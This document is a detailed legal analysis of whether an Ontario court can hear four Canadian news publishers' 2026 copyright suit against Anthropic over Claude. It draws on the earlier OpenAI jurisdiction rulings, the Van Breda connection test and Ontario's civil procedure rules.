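# Ontario court jurisdiction over Anthropic in the Canadian news publishers' copyright suit

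## The claim against Anthropic and the questions a court must answer

On 6 October 2026, four Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, in an Ontario court. The plaintiffs are Postmedia, which owns the National Post and many regional papers; Torstar, which publishes the Toronto Star; The Globe and Mail; and The Canadian Press, a national news agency. They say Anthropic copied their journalism without permission to build Claude and still copies their articles to answer users' questions. Before ruling on these claims, the court may have to decide whether it can hear the case, because Anthropic is based in California and much of the alleged copying may have happened on computers in the United States.

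### What the publishers allege

The main allegations, none of which has been proved in court, appear in The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026), a report by one of the plaintiffs on its own lawsuit. The publishers accuse Anthropic of deliberately scraping (accessing and copying) huge quantities of text from the internet, including their own websites, and using it to develop Claude. They say the scraping continues in response to users' prompts. They also say Anthropic got around technical measures they had set up to restrict copying and broke their websites' terms of use. Finally, they plead unjust enrichment, meaning that Anthropic gained at their expense and has no legal reason to keep the gain.

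These complaints rest on different areas of law. Copyright infringement and the circumvention of technical protection fall under the Copyright Act, a federal statute. Terms of use, if they bind visitors at all, do so as a contract, and unjust enrichment comes from judge-made law. So even if Anthropic persuaded a court that the Copyright Act does not cover copying done in the United States, that alone would not defeat the contract and enrichment claims.

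Press reports up to 19 October had given neither the court file number nor the damages or other remedies that the publishers want, according to PayAuthors' *Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sue Anthropic* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of AI copyright disputes. The Canadian Press calls the defendant "Anthropic", without saying which company or companies in the group the publishers have sued. This matters because an Ontario court generally has to find a basis for its jurisdiction over each defendant separately.

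### The earlier suit against OpenAI

The same four publishers had already sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in Ontario on 28 November 2024. CBC/Radio-Canada, the national public broadcaster, joined them in that suit but not in the one against Anthropic. Toronto Star Newspapers' *Statement of Claim* (2024) named ten OpenAI companies as defendants, all registered in Delaware with head offices in California. OpenAI asked the Ontario Superior Court to end the case for lack of jurisdiction or, failing that, to leave it to the American courts. On 7 November 2025 Justice Kimmel, the motion judge, allowed the claim to proceed against six of the companies and dismissed it against OpenAI GP and three entities connected with OpenAI's startup fund. The Court of Appeal for Ontario dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, as The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against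 OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reported that day.

The publishers seem to have modelled the new claim on their 2024 claim against OpenAI. The passages that The Canadian Press quotes repeat phrases from the 2024 claim nearly word for word, with Anthropic's name in place of OpenAI's, including the definition of scraping and the complaint that the company built an "expansive suite" of services without a licence. In 2024 the plaintiffs claimed credit for "the bulk" of Canada's journalistic content, but in 2026, without the public broadcaster, they claim "a significant portion" of it. Where the press gives only an outline, the 2024 claim is therefore a fair guide to what the publishers probably plead against Anthropic, though it is not evidence of what Anthropic did. The publishers will have to allege facts about Anthropic's own crawlers, customers and contracts, and support any that Anthropic contests.

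The 2024 claim also gives an idea of the stakes. The four publishers now suing Anthropic counted at least 12.5 million works they had put online since 2015, and said they owned or exclusively licensed about 7.45 million of these. As an alternative to proving their losses, they asked for $20,000 per work in statutory damages, which the Copyright Act allows without such proof. At that rate, the 7.45 million works would come to about $149 billion, though the publishers allowed for the judge to set a lower amount.

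### Crawling, training and retrieval

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. It runs on a computer that its operator owns or rents. The crawler requests a page from the publisher's server, which sends it back, and then saves a copy. If the publisher's server is in Toronto and the crawler's is in Virginia, a lawyer can describe the copying as happening in Ontario, in the United States, or in both.

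A company can also obtain articles indirectly. In 2024, Toronto Star Newspapers and the other plaintiffs said that OpenAI might have taken some of their articles from the sites of licensed partners or from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A company that downloads an article from an archive never contacts the publisher's server, so the publishers would find it harder to argue that the copying was connected to Ontario, and harder still to argue that the company accepted their terms of use by visiting their site.

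After collecting the text, developers assemble it into datasets for training. The model processes this text while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, until the model can predict well which words are likely to follow a given passage. Training takes place in data centres, so the obvious defence for an American company is that the data centres, and the copies made inside them, were outside Canada.

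Retrieval happens later, when the product is in use. A user asks a question, the system fetches relevant web content, and the model draws on that content in its answer. In their claim against OpenAI, the publishers described a second body of data, separate from the training data, which the company keeps refreshing in response to prompts. Retrieval can have much closer ties to Ontario than training does. A reader in Ottawa may ask about a story on a Toronto newspaper's site and receive the answer in Ottawa, even if the model runs in another country. Retrieval also continues from day to day after a model's training has ended.

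In the OpenAI case, the company's lawyers argued that if anyone had used copyrighted material, it had happened in the United States, while the publishers replied that their content "resides in Canada", according to World Press Freedom Canada (2025). These statements could both be true, because the first is about where the copying and training took place and the second is about where the articles were beforehand. The publishers also said that only OpenAI knew exactly when, from where and how it had copied their work, and they would presumably say the same of Anthropic. A judge who rules on jurisdiction at the start of a case has to do so without much of that information.

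### The courts involved

The Superior Court of Justice is Ontario's main trial court for civil cases. The publishers filed the OpenAI suit on its Commercial List, a Toronto branch for business disputes. Press reports say only that the Anthropic suit is in "an Ontario court", but that is almost certainly the Superior Court, since the province's other trial court deals mostly with criminal and family cases. Appeals go to the Court of Appeal for Ontario, whose rulings Superior Court judges must follow.

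Above both is the Supreme Court of Canada, which hears most civil appeals only if it first grants permission, known as leave. It did so on 13 November 2025 in *NHK Spring v. Cheung*, a price-fixing case from British Columbia. The defendants are foreign manufacturers of a hard-drive component who have no presence in Canada and made no sales there. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, made submissions in that appeal on how a court should decide where a wrong took place when the wrongdoer acts through digital technology. The same question arises throughout the publishers' claims.

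The Federal Court is separate from the Ontario courts, and neither hears appeals from the other. It has only the powers that federal statutes give it. Those statutes allow it to hear copyright cases, so a copyright owner can usually choose between the Federal Court and a provincial superior court. It generally cannot hear an ordinary contract dispute between private companies, which may be one reason the publishers, whose suit includes a terms-of-use claim, sued in the Superior Court.

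### Four questions that are easily confused

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean several different things. In an analysis of the OpenAI ruling, the copyright lawyer Sookman (2025) explains that this is confusing partly because courts often apply some version of a "real and substantial connection" test to more than one of them, even though the analysis differs each time. Four questions matter for the claim against Anthropic.

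**Personal jurisdiction** is a court's power over a particular defendant. For a foreign company, it depends on links between the province and the company or the dispute. The court must decide whether Anthropic's dealings with Ontario, such as any sales of Claude to customers there, give it power over a company based in San Francisco. If they do not, the publishers cannot pursue Anthropic in Ontario, but they can still sue it in its home courts. Four OpenAI companies left the case at this step.

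**Subject-matter jurisdiction** is a court's power to decide a given kind of claim, whoever the parties are. For example, it determines whether the Superior Court may rule on a breach of a newspaper's terms of use in the same case as a copyright infringement. An objection on this ground would be as strong for a defendant based in Toronto as for a foreign one. It is also hard to win. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), by Lenczner Slaght, the law firm that acts for the publishers against OpenAI, reports the motion judge's explanation that the Superior Court can hear any kind of claim unless a statute or an arbitration agreement takes that power away. The judge contrasted this with the Federal Court, which has no such general power.

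A court that has jurisdiction may still decline to use it under the rule of ***forum non conveniens***, if the defendant shows that another court is clearly more appropriate. The Ontario judge might have to decide, for instance, whether the publishers should sue Anthropic in California, near its engineers and records. The publishers would then lose a legal advantage as well as convenience. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the year, Lenczner Slaght partners Lepore and Sanft (2026) argue that the Canadian exception for "fair dealing" covers only purposes listed in the Copyright Act and is narrower than "fair use", the defence on which AI companies rely in the United States.

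**Territorial reach** is the question of whether the Canadian Copyright Act applies to acts done partly or wholly abroad. A judge with full power over Anthropic could still find that copying a Globe and Mail article onto a server in the United States did not infringe Canadian copyright, and the claim about that copy would then fail on the law. On 24 November 2026, the Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta because the copying and training for Meta's Llama models had happened in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a post on a writing-software company's news blog.

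That decision came eleven days after the Court of Appeal let the OpenAI case go on, but the two courts were answering different questions. Sookman points out that the motion judge did not decide whether the alleged infringements fall within the Act's territorial scope, and that OpenAI can still argue later that they do not. Both kinds of question can arise in one case. In the hard-drive appeal, as CIPPIC describes it, the Supreme Court has to consider whether Canadian competition law applies to a foreign conspiracy and whether Canadian courts have jurisdiction over it.

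### What Anthropic has said so far

The Canadian Press reported that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by 19 October 2026. Neither that report nor the PayAuthors entry mentions an objection to the court's jurisdiction, so an objection is only a possibility.

The inference that Anthropic will contest jurisdiction is fairly strong. OpenAI did so in the same province against the same publishers, arguing, in Karadeglija's (2025) summary, that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done its training and crawling elsewhere. Lepore and Sanft wrote in February 2026 that many defendants in Canadian suits over AI were contesting jurisdiction. Anthropic has also faced such a suit before, in British Columbia, where the author James Bernard MacKinnon proposed a class action against Anthropic PBC in May 2025, according to Coast Reporter's *B.C. author claims AI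 company used his work without consent*.

Anthropic might not object to jurisdiction, mainly because OpenAI did and lost twice. Its lawyers might prefer to save the time and money and argue territorial reach instead, an issue on which Meta has just won in the Federal Court. But they might object if they think that Anthropic's links to Ontario are weaker than OpenAI's, or that the publishers have sued a company in the group that has no dealings with the province.

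## How and when a foreign company can object in Ontario

A foreign company that wants to contest an Ontario court's power over it must do so before answering the claim. If it answers first, it usually loses the right to object, even if its links to the province are weak. A provincial regulation, the *Rules of Civil Procedure* (1990), sets out most of the procedure, which starts with a step the publishers must take.

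### Serving a company in California

A plaintiff brings a defendant into a lawsuit by serving it, which means formally delivering the statement of claim. Rule 17.02 lists the kinds of claim that a plaintiff may serve outside Ontario without first getting a judge's permission (called leave). Several fit the publishers' case: a tort (a civil wrong) committed in Ontario, a contract made or broken there, a request for an injunction over conduct there, and a claim against anyone who carries on business there. In the statement of claim, the plaintiff must identify the categories it relies on and plead facts that fit them. Since 2014 the list has not included claims against defendants who are merely necessary parties to a case against someone else. So the publishers could not use rule 17.02 to serve an Anthropic holding company just because they had a good claim against its sister company.

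The publishers can serve the claim abroad if it fits a category, but that does not prove personal jurisdiction. Personal jurisdiction depends on a separate connection test from the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Club Resorts v. Van Breda*, though the test and the categories overlap a good deal.

The publishers also have to deliver the claim properly. Canada and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court papers across borders. Under rule 17.05(3), a plaintiff can send the claim through the American government's designated authority or use a direct method that both the treaty and Ontario's rules permit. The United States allows direct methods, so a process server could hand the claim to an Anthropic officer in San Francisco.

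Ontario judges have been strict about this. In a case summarised on the legal news site Mondaq, a junior judicial officer approved service that had not followed the Convention. The foreign defendant appealed without accepting Ontario's jurisdiction, and Justice O'Marra set the approval aside, holding that where the Convention applies, documents must be served under it. A similar ruling would help Anthropic little, because the publishers have six months from the date the court issues a claim to serve it and could use that time to serve it again correctly.

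### The motions available

A motion is a request for a court order before trial. Anthropic could use three provisions, and a single motion can combine them.

The main rule for objecting is Rule 17.06, which lets a defendant served outside Ontario ask the judge to set aside the service or stay (suspend) the case. The defendant can argue that the rules did not authorise service abroad, which is how it contests personal jurisdiction in practice, or that Ontario is not a convenient place for the case. Even if the publishers chose the wrong category for service abroad, the judge can refuse the request and approve the service after the fact if a court would have given leave for it.

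Under Rule 21.01(3), a defendant can object that the court has no jurisdiction over the subject matter. OpenAI raised an unusually broad version of this objection. According to Sookman, it argued that the court's subject-matter jurisdiction extended only as far as the Copyright Act's territorial reach, and that a claim about copying in the United States fell outside both. The motion judge held that the Act's territorial scope was irrelevant to subject-matter jurisdiction. Anthropic could expect the same answer if it made the same argument.

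Section 106 of the Courts of Justice Act, the statute that sets up Ontario's courts, lets judges stay any case on terms they consider just. A defendant can rely on it to argue that another court is clearly more appropriate. A judge who grants a stay on that ground can attach conditions, such as requiring Anthropic to agree not to contest jurisdiction in California.

Ontario is reforming its civil procedure, but its 2026 amendments include little that affects these steps. *O. Reg. 2/26* covers where in the province a case starts and when it can be moved. *O. Reg. 3/26* added forms for motions on appeal, and *O. Reg. 275/26* rewrote the certificate in which lawyers confirm that the authorities they cite are authentic.

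Larger changes may follow. A working group delivered its final report on the reform in December 2025 (Matthews, 2026, *A New Era For Civil Litigation In Ontario*). In May 2026 the attorney general and the former chief justice announced that changes planned for that year would cut the cost of service, clarify default judgment and prescribe what parties file on motions before trial (Ontario Courts, 2026, *Statement*). They gave no dates but promised lawyers advance notice. The time limits below are the long-standing ones, and a change to the rules on service or default could alter them.

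### Attornment

Attornment means accepting a court's jurisdiction by taking part in the case on its merits. It can give an Ontario court power over a company that has no other connection to Ontario.

The clearest way to attorn is to deliver a statement of defence. A defendant has to bring its rule 17.06 motion before delivering either that or a notice of intent to defend. The notice is the easier mistake to make, because it is a short form that gives a defendant ten more days to prepare its defence and looks like a harmless request for time. Under rule 16.01(2), which caselaw.ninja's *Service of Legal Documents (ROCP)* reproduces, a party who never received the claim also counts as served from the day it delivers either document. Suing the publishers back or demanding their documents for use at trial would also be hard to reconcile with an objection to the court's power.

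Rule 17.06 provides that making a motion under it is not a submission to the court, but it does not expressly protect a motion about subject matter under rule 21. In the OpenAI case, the judge had to consider whether the company had attorned by bringing a rule 21 motion, and she found that it had not. Wolanski and Taillieu, in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, report her reasoning that attornment "is not entrapment" and requires a deliberate, voluntary act from which a court can reasonably infer that the party was prepared to submit. OpenAI had made clear from the outset that it intended to contest jurisdiction.

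OpenAI took several steps in the Ontario court to support its objection without attorning. It agreed to a confidentiality order, filed affidavits (sworn written statements), let the publishers' lawyers cross-examine its witnesses, and asked the judge to seal part of the record. In *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's August ruling on the sealing request, the judge still described OpenAI as contesting jurisdiction "without attorning". Anthropic could safely take the same steps to support its own objection, and it could ask the publishers for more time, provided it said in writing that it was reserving its objection.

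A motion to strike asks the court to end a claim early because the claim cannot succeed in law even if its alleged facts are true. It is riskier, since the court must rule on the claim itself. A cautious defendant would put the jurisdiction motion first and say that it wants a ruling on the motion to strike only if the jurisdiction motion fails. Sookman notes that OpenAI relied on no procedural rule under which it would have expressly asked the judge to dismiss the claims on territorial grounds. OpenAI may have feared attorning, though he does not say so.

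### Who has to prove what

At this stage, the judge takes the facts in the statement of claim as true unless the defendant contradicts them with evidence. The publishers don't have to prove that Anthropic copied anything. If they plead that Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions to people in Ontario and Anthropic files no evidence to contradict it, the judge assumes that it does.

If Anthropic files evidence against a connecting factor (a link to Ontario, such as doing business there, that leads the court to presume jurisdiction), the publishers must show a "good arguable case" that the factor exists. Ontario judges have treated this as no more than a serious question to be tried, or some chance of success. That is well below the ordinary civil standard, which requires a party to show that its version is more likely than not to be true. So a judge can find a good arguable case that copying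 took place in Ontario, and the trial judge can still find later that it did not.

If an Anthropic witness swears that the company the publishers have sued has no customers and that a sister company signs all the contracts, the publishers can no longer rest on their pleading. They might produce a subscription agreement that names the company they sued, or get the witness to concede in cross-examination that it receives the money. Either would probably be enough, because the judge does not choose between the two sides' accounts. If the publishers found no such evidence, the company would have a good chance of getting out of the case. Four OpenAI companies got out of their case in much this way, because the publishers had not shown that those companies were involved in the alleged conduct.

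Once the publishers establish a connecting factor, the burden shifts to Anthropic to show that the factor does not reflect a real relationship between the dispute and Ontario. Anthropic would also bear the burden on *forum non conveniens*. The subject-matter objection depends mainly on legislation, so evidence matters little to it.

### The evidence OpenAI filed

OpenAI wanted to show which parts of its AI business were connected to Ontario or Canada and which were not. The public version of the August ruling describes the confidential parts of OpenAI's evidence only by topic, but the topics show how the company divided the work.

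Robert Wu gave evidence about which companies in the corporate group operated, which belonged to the startup fund, and how they shared services and licences. Colin Reid covered web crawling and fetching, including what data the systems collected and where the company stored it. Shantanu Jain covered training and running finished models, including the locations of the computing clusters and training data. In June 2025, Reid filed a second affidavit in reply, and another witness, Mark Baker, also filed a reply affidavit on related technical matters.

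By filing evidence to contest jurisdiction, OpenAI gave the publishers' lawyers sworn information on some of the matters they had said only OpenAI knew about, and a chance to question the people who gave it. The confidentiality order let the lawyers and a few designated representatives see the sensitive passages, but OpenAI produced no code, models, technical handbooks or agreements between its companies.

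OpenAI had to bring a separate motion to keep those passages from the public, which journalists from the Toronto Star and the CBC opposed. The judge granted it because competitors could otherwise use the information to gain an unearned advantage, and because a company should not have to choose between making its case and protecting its secrets. She limited the sealing order to the jurisdiction motion and warned OpenAI not to presume the order would continue if the case stayed in Ontario. Anthropic would have to prove similar things about its crawler, ClaudeBot, and its data centres, and would probably want the same protection.

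### A worked timetable

To show how the rules work, we assume that the publishers served Anthropic in California on Tuesday 20 October 2026. They filed on 6 October and had six months to serve, so they might have waited until 6 April 2027.

A defendant who receives a claim in the United States has 40 days to deliver a defence, double the time a defendant in Ontario gets. Forty days from 20 October is Sunday 29 November. When a period ends on a weekend, the deadline moves to the next working day, so the last day to defend would be Monday 30 November 2026. Filing a notice of intent to defend would extend the deadline to Wednesday 9 December, but the defendant would give up its objection to jurisdiction.

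Rule 17.06 sets no deadline in days and only requires the defendant to bring its motion before it defends. The last safe day to object is therefore also 30 November. After that, the publishers could ask the court to note Anthropic in default. Anthropic would then count as having admitted the facts in the claim, and it would need the publishers' consent or a judge's permission to defend. In a case this large, the lawyers would more likely agree on an extension, and the judge would set a schedule.

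The OpenAI case is the best guide to how long an objection takes. The table applies that case's timing to Anthropic, counting from the date the publishers filed against it.

| Step | OpenAI case | Days after filing | Same pace for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim filed | 28 November 2024 | 0 | 6 October 2026 |
| Defendant's first affidavits | 15–16 April 2025 | 138–139 | Late February 2027 |
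| Reply affidavits | 17 June 2025 | 201 | Late April 2027 |
| Jurisdiction hearing | 10 September 2025 | 286 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Ruling | 7 November 2025 | 344 | Mid-September 2027 |
| Appeal dismissed | 13 November 2026 | 715 | September 2028 |

If Anthropic objects, a hearing between July and September 2027 therefore seems likely. It could come sooner, because lawyers on both sides can now work from a ruling on nearly the same claim, or later if the publishers were slow to serve Anthropic or the parties fight over confidential evidence.

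### Anthropic's choices

Objecting would probably keep Anthropic from having to answer the substance of the claim until at least the autumn of 2027, and it might remove some companies from the case. Anthropic would have to pay its legal fees, plus part of the publishers' costs if it loses, and give sworn evidence about its crawlers and data centres. Delay can be useful in itself. In *No Surprise*, an opinion piece on the OpenAI ruling, Stephens predicted that OpenAI would probably lose its appeal but gain time to negotiate licences with the publishers. OpenAI did lose the appeal. But if retrieval infringes copyright, each further month of retrieval adds to what Anthropic may owe.

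Anthropic would give up its objection to personal jurisdiction if it defended on the merits. It would keep its other defences, including the argument that the Copyright Act does not apply to copying done in the United States. It would also have to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath much sooner, and on far more subjects than a jurisdiction motion covers.

A motion to strike, like the one that defeated the authors' claim against Meta in the Federal Court, could be quicker than either. But when the motion argues that a claim discloses no valid cause of action, an Ontario judge generally looks only at the claim and hears no evidence. Anthropic could not file an affidavit about where its servers are. It would have to rely on the publishers' own pleading to show that the copying happened abroad, and their lawyers have good reason to avoid saying so. If the motion failed,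 Anthropic might also have attorned by bringing it.

A settlement would avoid the question of jurisdiction, probably in return for a licence fee. OpenAI has made licensing deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times and News Corp, among others, while fighting other publishers in court. Anthropic could negotiate without accepting the court's jurisdiction, but the 40-day period would keep running during the talks, so it would still need a written extension.

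## The connection test and whether Anthropic does business in Ontario

An Ontario judge deciding whether the court has jurisdiction over Anthropic will use the test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Club Resorts Ltd. v. Van Breda* (2012). The decision dealt with two Ontario lawsuits over holiday accidents in Cuba. Morgan Van Breda suffered catastrophic injuries on a beach, and Claude Charron died while scuba diving. Club Resorts, a Cayman Islands company that managed the two hotels, was one of the defendants and argued unsuccessfully in both cases that Ontario's courts had no jurisdiction over it.

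### How the test works

The plaintiff has to establish a connecting factor. For torts, the Supreme Court listed four, and any one of them is enough:

- The defendant lives in the province or, if it is a company, has its head office there.
- The defendant carries on business in the province.
- The tort took place in the province.
- A contract connected with the dispute came into being in the province.

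Once the plaintiff establishes one of these, the judge presumes that the court has jurisdiction. The defendant can rebut that presumption by proving that the link between the dispute and the province is weak or unreal. If the plaintiff establishes none, the claim against that defendant normally ends. The list applies to the publishers' main claim because Canadian courts treat copyright infringement as a tort created by statute.

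The Supreme Court chose a short list of connecting factors so that people could predict with reasonable confidence where they might be sued. It rejected a system in which each judge weighed everything case by case, and it told judges not to add up several weaker links that are not on the list. The publishers therefore cannot rely on their own presence in Toronto, because the plaintiff's location is not a connecting factor. They also cannot rely on having lost readers or revenue there. The Court refused to presume jurisdiction from the place where a plaintiff suffers damage, since a person hurt in one country may feel the pain in a second and later in a third.

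The law firm Miller Canfield's article on the OpenAI ruling, *No Office, No Problem*, therefore goes too far in suggesting that Canadian courts may take a case whenever a foreign company's products affect Canadian intellectual property or users. An effect in Canada is not on the list, so the publishers have to point to something Anthropic did or agreed to in Ontario.

Judges can add a factor if it resembles the existing ones and has support in earlier cases, statutes or the law of comparable countries. Sookman mentions one such addition, property in the province that relates to the claim. He also notes that the Supreme Court restated the test in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo* in 2025, so the 2012 framework is still current.

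The publishers benefit a good deal from the decision's rule that a judge who finds a real and substantial connection must take the whole case, not only the part most closely linked to the province. The Supreme Court thought it would be unfair to make someone sue for a tort in Manitoba and for related restitution in Nova Scotia. So if Anthropic's business in Ontario is a sufficient link for the copyright claim, the Ontario court can also hear the contract and unjust enrichment claims.

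Anthropic has its head office in San Francisco, so the publishers will need one of the other three factors. Carrying on business is attractive to them because it depends on the company's general activities, so they would not have to show where any particular article was when Anthropic copied it.

### When a company carries on business in a province

The Supreme Court approved this factor with some hesitation because it worried that a loose definition would let almost any court hear claims against companies in certain lines of business, wherever the events had happened. Actively advertising in a province or having a website that people there can open is therefore not enough. The company needs "some form of actual, not only virtual, presence", such as keeping an office in the province or visiting it regularly.

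In the diving case, the Supreme Court found that Club Resorts carried on business in Ontario because its representatives came to the province regularly and it benefited from an office there. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether a company that sells only online carries on business in the province.

Directly after the sentence about actual presence, the judges wrote that nobody had asked them to decide whether, or when, "e-trade" in a province would amount to presence there. They didn't define e-trade, but selling subscriptions to an online service is an obvious example. The 2012 decision is therefore clear about a company that merely has a website, but not about one that earns money from Ontario customers through its website.

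OpenAI and Anthropic are both in that open category. A person in Ottawa can create an account, accept a contract, pay each month and use the product every day without meeting an employee. This is a "virtual" presence, but a much more substantial relationship than looking at a hotel's web page.

### The facts about OpenAI

The motion judge rejected OpenAI's argument that it did no business in Ontario, at least for some of its companies. By Sookman's account, she relied on the following facts:

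- OpenAI's crawler and search tools gathered material from the web, some of it from Canadian sites.
- The company built its models with that material.
- People in Ontario could use its products.
- It had entered into contracts in the province.
- It owned trademarks and advertised.

Sookman stresses that all of this was virtual. The judge did not base her finding on an office, employee or server in the province. *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght, lists only Canadian customers, contracts and trademarks as the basis for the finding.

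These facts differ in strength as evidence. The Supreme Court said in 2012 that advertising is not enough by itself. A trademark is also weak evidence, because registration covers the whole country and a company can register a mark in Canada before it has any customers in Ontario. Crawling is more closely related to the lawsuit, but a company that only collected pages from Ontario and sold nothing there would be an unusual example of one doing business in the province. A supplier's contracts with paying customers are the most natural evidence of business, and the other facts would look weak without them.

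Personal jurisdiction depends on links to Ontario, but several of the facts in these accounts concern Canada as a whole. Mondaq's *Canadian Media vs. OpenAI*, another law firm's summary, describes scraping of "Canadian websites" but places the contracts and commercial offerings in Ontario. The difference probably mattered little for OpenAI, since a service with many Canadian customers will have many in the country's most populous province. It could matter more for a company whose physical activities are in Alberta.

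### The reasoning from *Equustek*

The motion judge relied on the British Columbia decisions in *Equustek v. Google* to apply the law to these virtual activities. Equustek, a small technology company in that province, had sued a former distributor for misusing its products and trade secrets. The distributor left British Columbia but kept selling online. Equustek then asked the court to make Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results, although Google was not a party to the lawsuit and had not wronged Equustek.

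Google argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it because its servers, staff and offices were elsewhere. The British Columbia courts nevertheless held that it carried out key parts of its business in the province. Sookman explains that they looked at how Google made its money. Its crawler, Googlebot, gathered information, and Google used information it had collected to sell services under contract to people in British Columbia. The courts treated the collecting and selling as one business, part of which took place in the province.

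An AI company similarly collects newspaper articles in the province as raw material and sells a finished product there, even if all the processing happens in American data centres. Retrieval fits the comparison even better, because the collecting and the paid service can be seconds apart.

Google had warned that reasoning of this kind would give every country jurisdiction over its search engine. Justice Fenlon, the first judge to hear the case, accepted in 2014 that it might, and attributed this to Google's decision to do business all over the world. That is a fair answer to a company that signs contracts with customers everywhere, but it gives rather little weight to the Supreme Court's 2012 warning that judges should avoid creating a form of universal jurisdiction.

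*Equustek* is weaker authority than its history suggests. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order against Google in 2017, but by then Google was challenging only the order's worldwide effect and no longer disputed the finding that it carried on business in British Columbia. The Court mentioned that finding but did not have to decide whether it was correct. British Columbia also has a statute on jurisdiction, which Ontario does not, though the statute's rule about carrying on business in the province closely resembles the factor in *Van Breda*. An Ontario judge can follow the British Columbia decisions on this point but does not have to.

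### Whether the company needs a physical presence

Sookman objects that the motion judge overlooked two later Supreme Court decisions. He reads *Chevron v. Yaiguaje* (2015) and *H.M.B. Holdings v. Antigua and Barbuda* (2021) as confirming that carrying on business requires a physical presence, not just a virtual one. If he is right, the finding about OpenAI was wrong in law, and the same finding about Anthropic would be wrong too unless the publishers could show that Anthropic had a physical presence in Ontario.

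In *Chevron*, Ecuadorian villagers who had won a judgment of about US$9.5 billion over oil pollution asked an Ontario court to enforce it against Chevron, the American parent, and its subsidiary Chevron Canada. Chevron Canada had an office in Mississauga, Ontario, with employees who dealt with customers in the province. The Supreme Court held that this was plainly enough for jurisdiction over the subsidiary. It described business premises as a compelling sign of presence and repeated the phrase about actual and virtual presence from *Van Breda*. Because Chevron Canada had a physical office, the court did not need to consider a company without one.

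In *H.M.B. Holdings*, the Supreme Court considered whether Antigua and Barbuda had carried on business in British Columbia, which mattered under an Ontario statute on enforcing judgments from other provinces. Antigua had contracts with four representatives in British Columbia who helped people apply to its citizenship programme for investors. The Court agreed with the lower courts that this did not amount to carrying on business there. It said that carrying on business requires some direct or indirect presence, together with business activity that continues for a period of time, and that a virtual presence short of an actual one is not enough.

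So Sookman is right about the general rule and that the motion judge should have dealt with it. *H.M.B. Holdings* is the harder of the two cases for the publishers, because the Supreme Court restated the rule without relaxing it nine years after *Van Breda*, when online commerce had become common. Antigua won even though it had representatives with a real presence in the province.

But neither decision settles how the rule applies to a business that sells online. Antigua's representatives ran their own businesses and helped applicants to a government programme, whereas Antigua did not supply a daily online service to thousands of subscribers. The Supreme Court did not answer the question about e-trade in either case, having set it aside in 2012. Saying that a virtual presence is insufficient when it "falls short" of an actual one also leaves some room to argue that sustained online trade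 can amount to an actual presence. That argument stretches ordinary language, though only modestly for a company whose product exists only online.

The publishers can also argue that *Chevron* arose in a different setting. The Supreme Court was applying an older rule, under which a company present in Ontario must answer there even for matters unrelated to the province. Requiring real premises makes sense when the consequence is such broad jurisdiction. Under *Van Breda*, a company can escape jurisdiction by showing that the dispute is unrelated to its Ontario business, so there is less need for a strict definition of doing business at the start. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the Supreme Court used the same language about actual presence in both settings.

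Anthropic could also cite a decision from Ontario's highest court. Cambridge LLP's *Ontario Court of Appeal rejects Ontario jurisdiction over foreign defendants* reports that the court refused jurisdiction because the defendants had no actual presence in the province. How much the decision would help Anthropic depends on what those defendants did in Ontario. A plaintiff has a much weaker case for jurisdiction over a foreign company whose website Ontarians could only read than over one that charged their credit cards every month.

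Under the Supreme Court's case law at the time, the better view is that a company needs more than a website and some advertising to be doing business in Ontario, but that large, lasting sales to Ontario customers might be enough without an office. The motion judge's conclusion about OpenAI is defensible on that basis, though her reasoning would have been stronger if she had dealt with the two decisions and explained why online sales were different. The Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal, but because a single factor can support jurisdiction, the dismissal alone does not prove that the court agreed with her on this factor.

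### How the judge sorted OpenAI's companies

The court needed a basis for jurisdiction over each of the ten companies, so a finding that "OpenAI" did business in Ontario would not have been enough. Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* names the six that stayed in the case: OpenAI Inc., OpenAI OpCo LLC, OpenAI LLC, OpenAI Holdings LLC, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global. These were the operating companies and their direct and indirect shareholders. OpenAI GP and the three startup-fund companies left the case because the publishers had not tied them to the alleged conduct.

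The result for the startup fund makes sense because the fund invested in young AI companies. Investing does not involve crawling a newspaper's website or selling ChatGPT in Toronto, and sharing a name with a company that does those things is not a connecting factor.

Keeping the shareholders in the case is harder to justify. A company does not ordinarily do business in a province just because it owns another company that does. If it did, every foreign parent of an Ontario subsidiary could be sued there. OpenAI Inc. was then the non-profit at the top of the group, only remotely connected to the contract with a subscriber in Ottawa. The low standard of proof probably made a difference, since OpenAI had not produced the agreements between its companies that might have shown which one did what.

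The publishers' lawyers should sue the company that makes the model and the company that sells it, and have evidence to support suing any others. MacKinnon's proposed class action in British Columbia named Anthropic PBC, the group's main company. If the publishers have done the same, and that company both develops Claude and contracts with Canadians, there may be little dispute over which companies belong in the case. If they have added more companies, each can ask to be removed. Anthropic Ireland, for instance, has contracted with Claude's European users. Unless it also had some role in Canada or in the alleged copying, an Ontario judge would have little reason to keep it in the case.

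### Anthropic's links to Ontario

Anthropic's activities in Canada have grown in 2026. *Anthropic wants to add 'gigawatts' of AI compute in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in August that the company was hiring local staff to lead data-centre development and community relations. Job postings suggested that it was planning data centres there. This is the kind of physical activity the Supreme Court had in mind, and it is much more tangible than anything the motion judge relied on against OpenAI.

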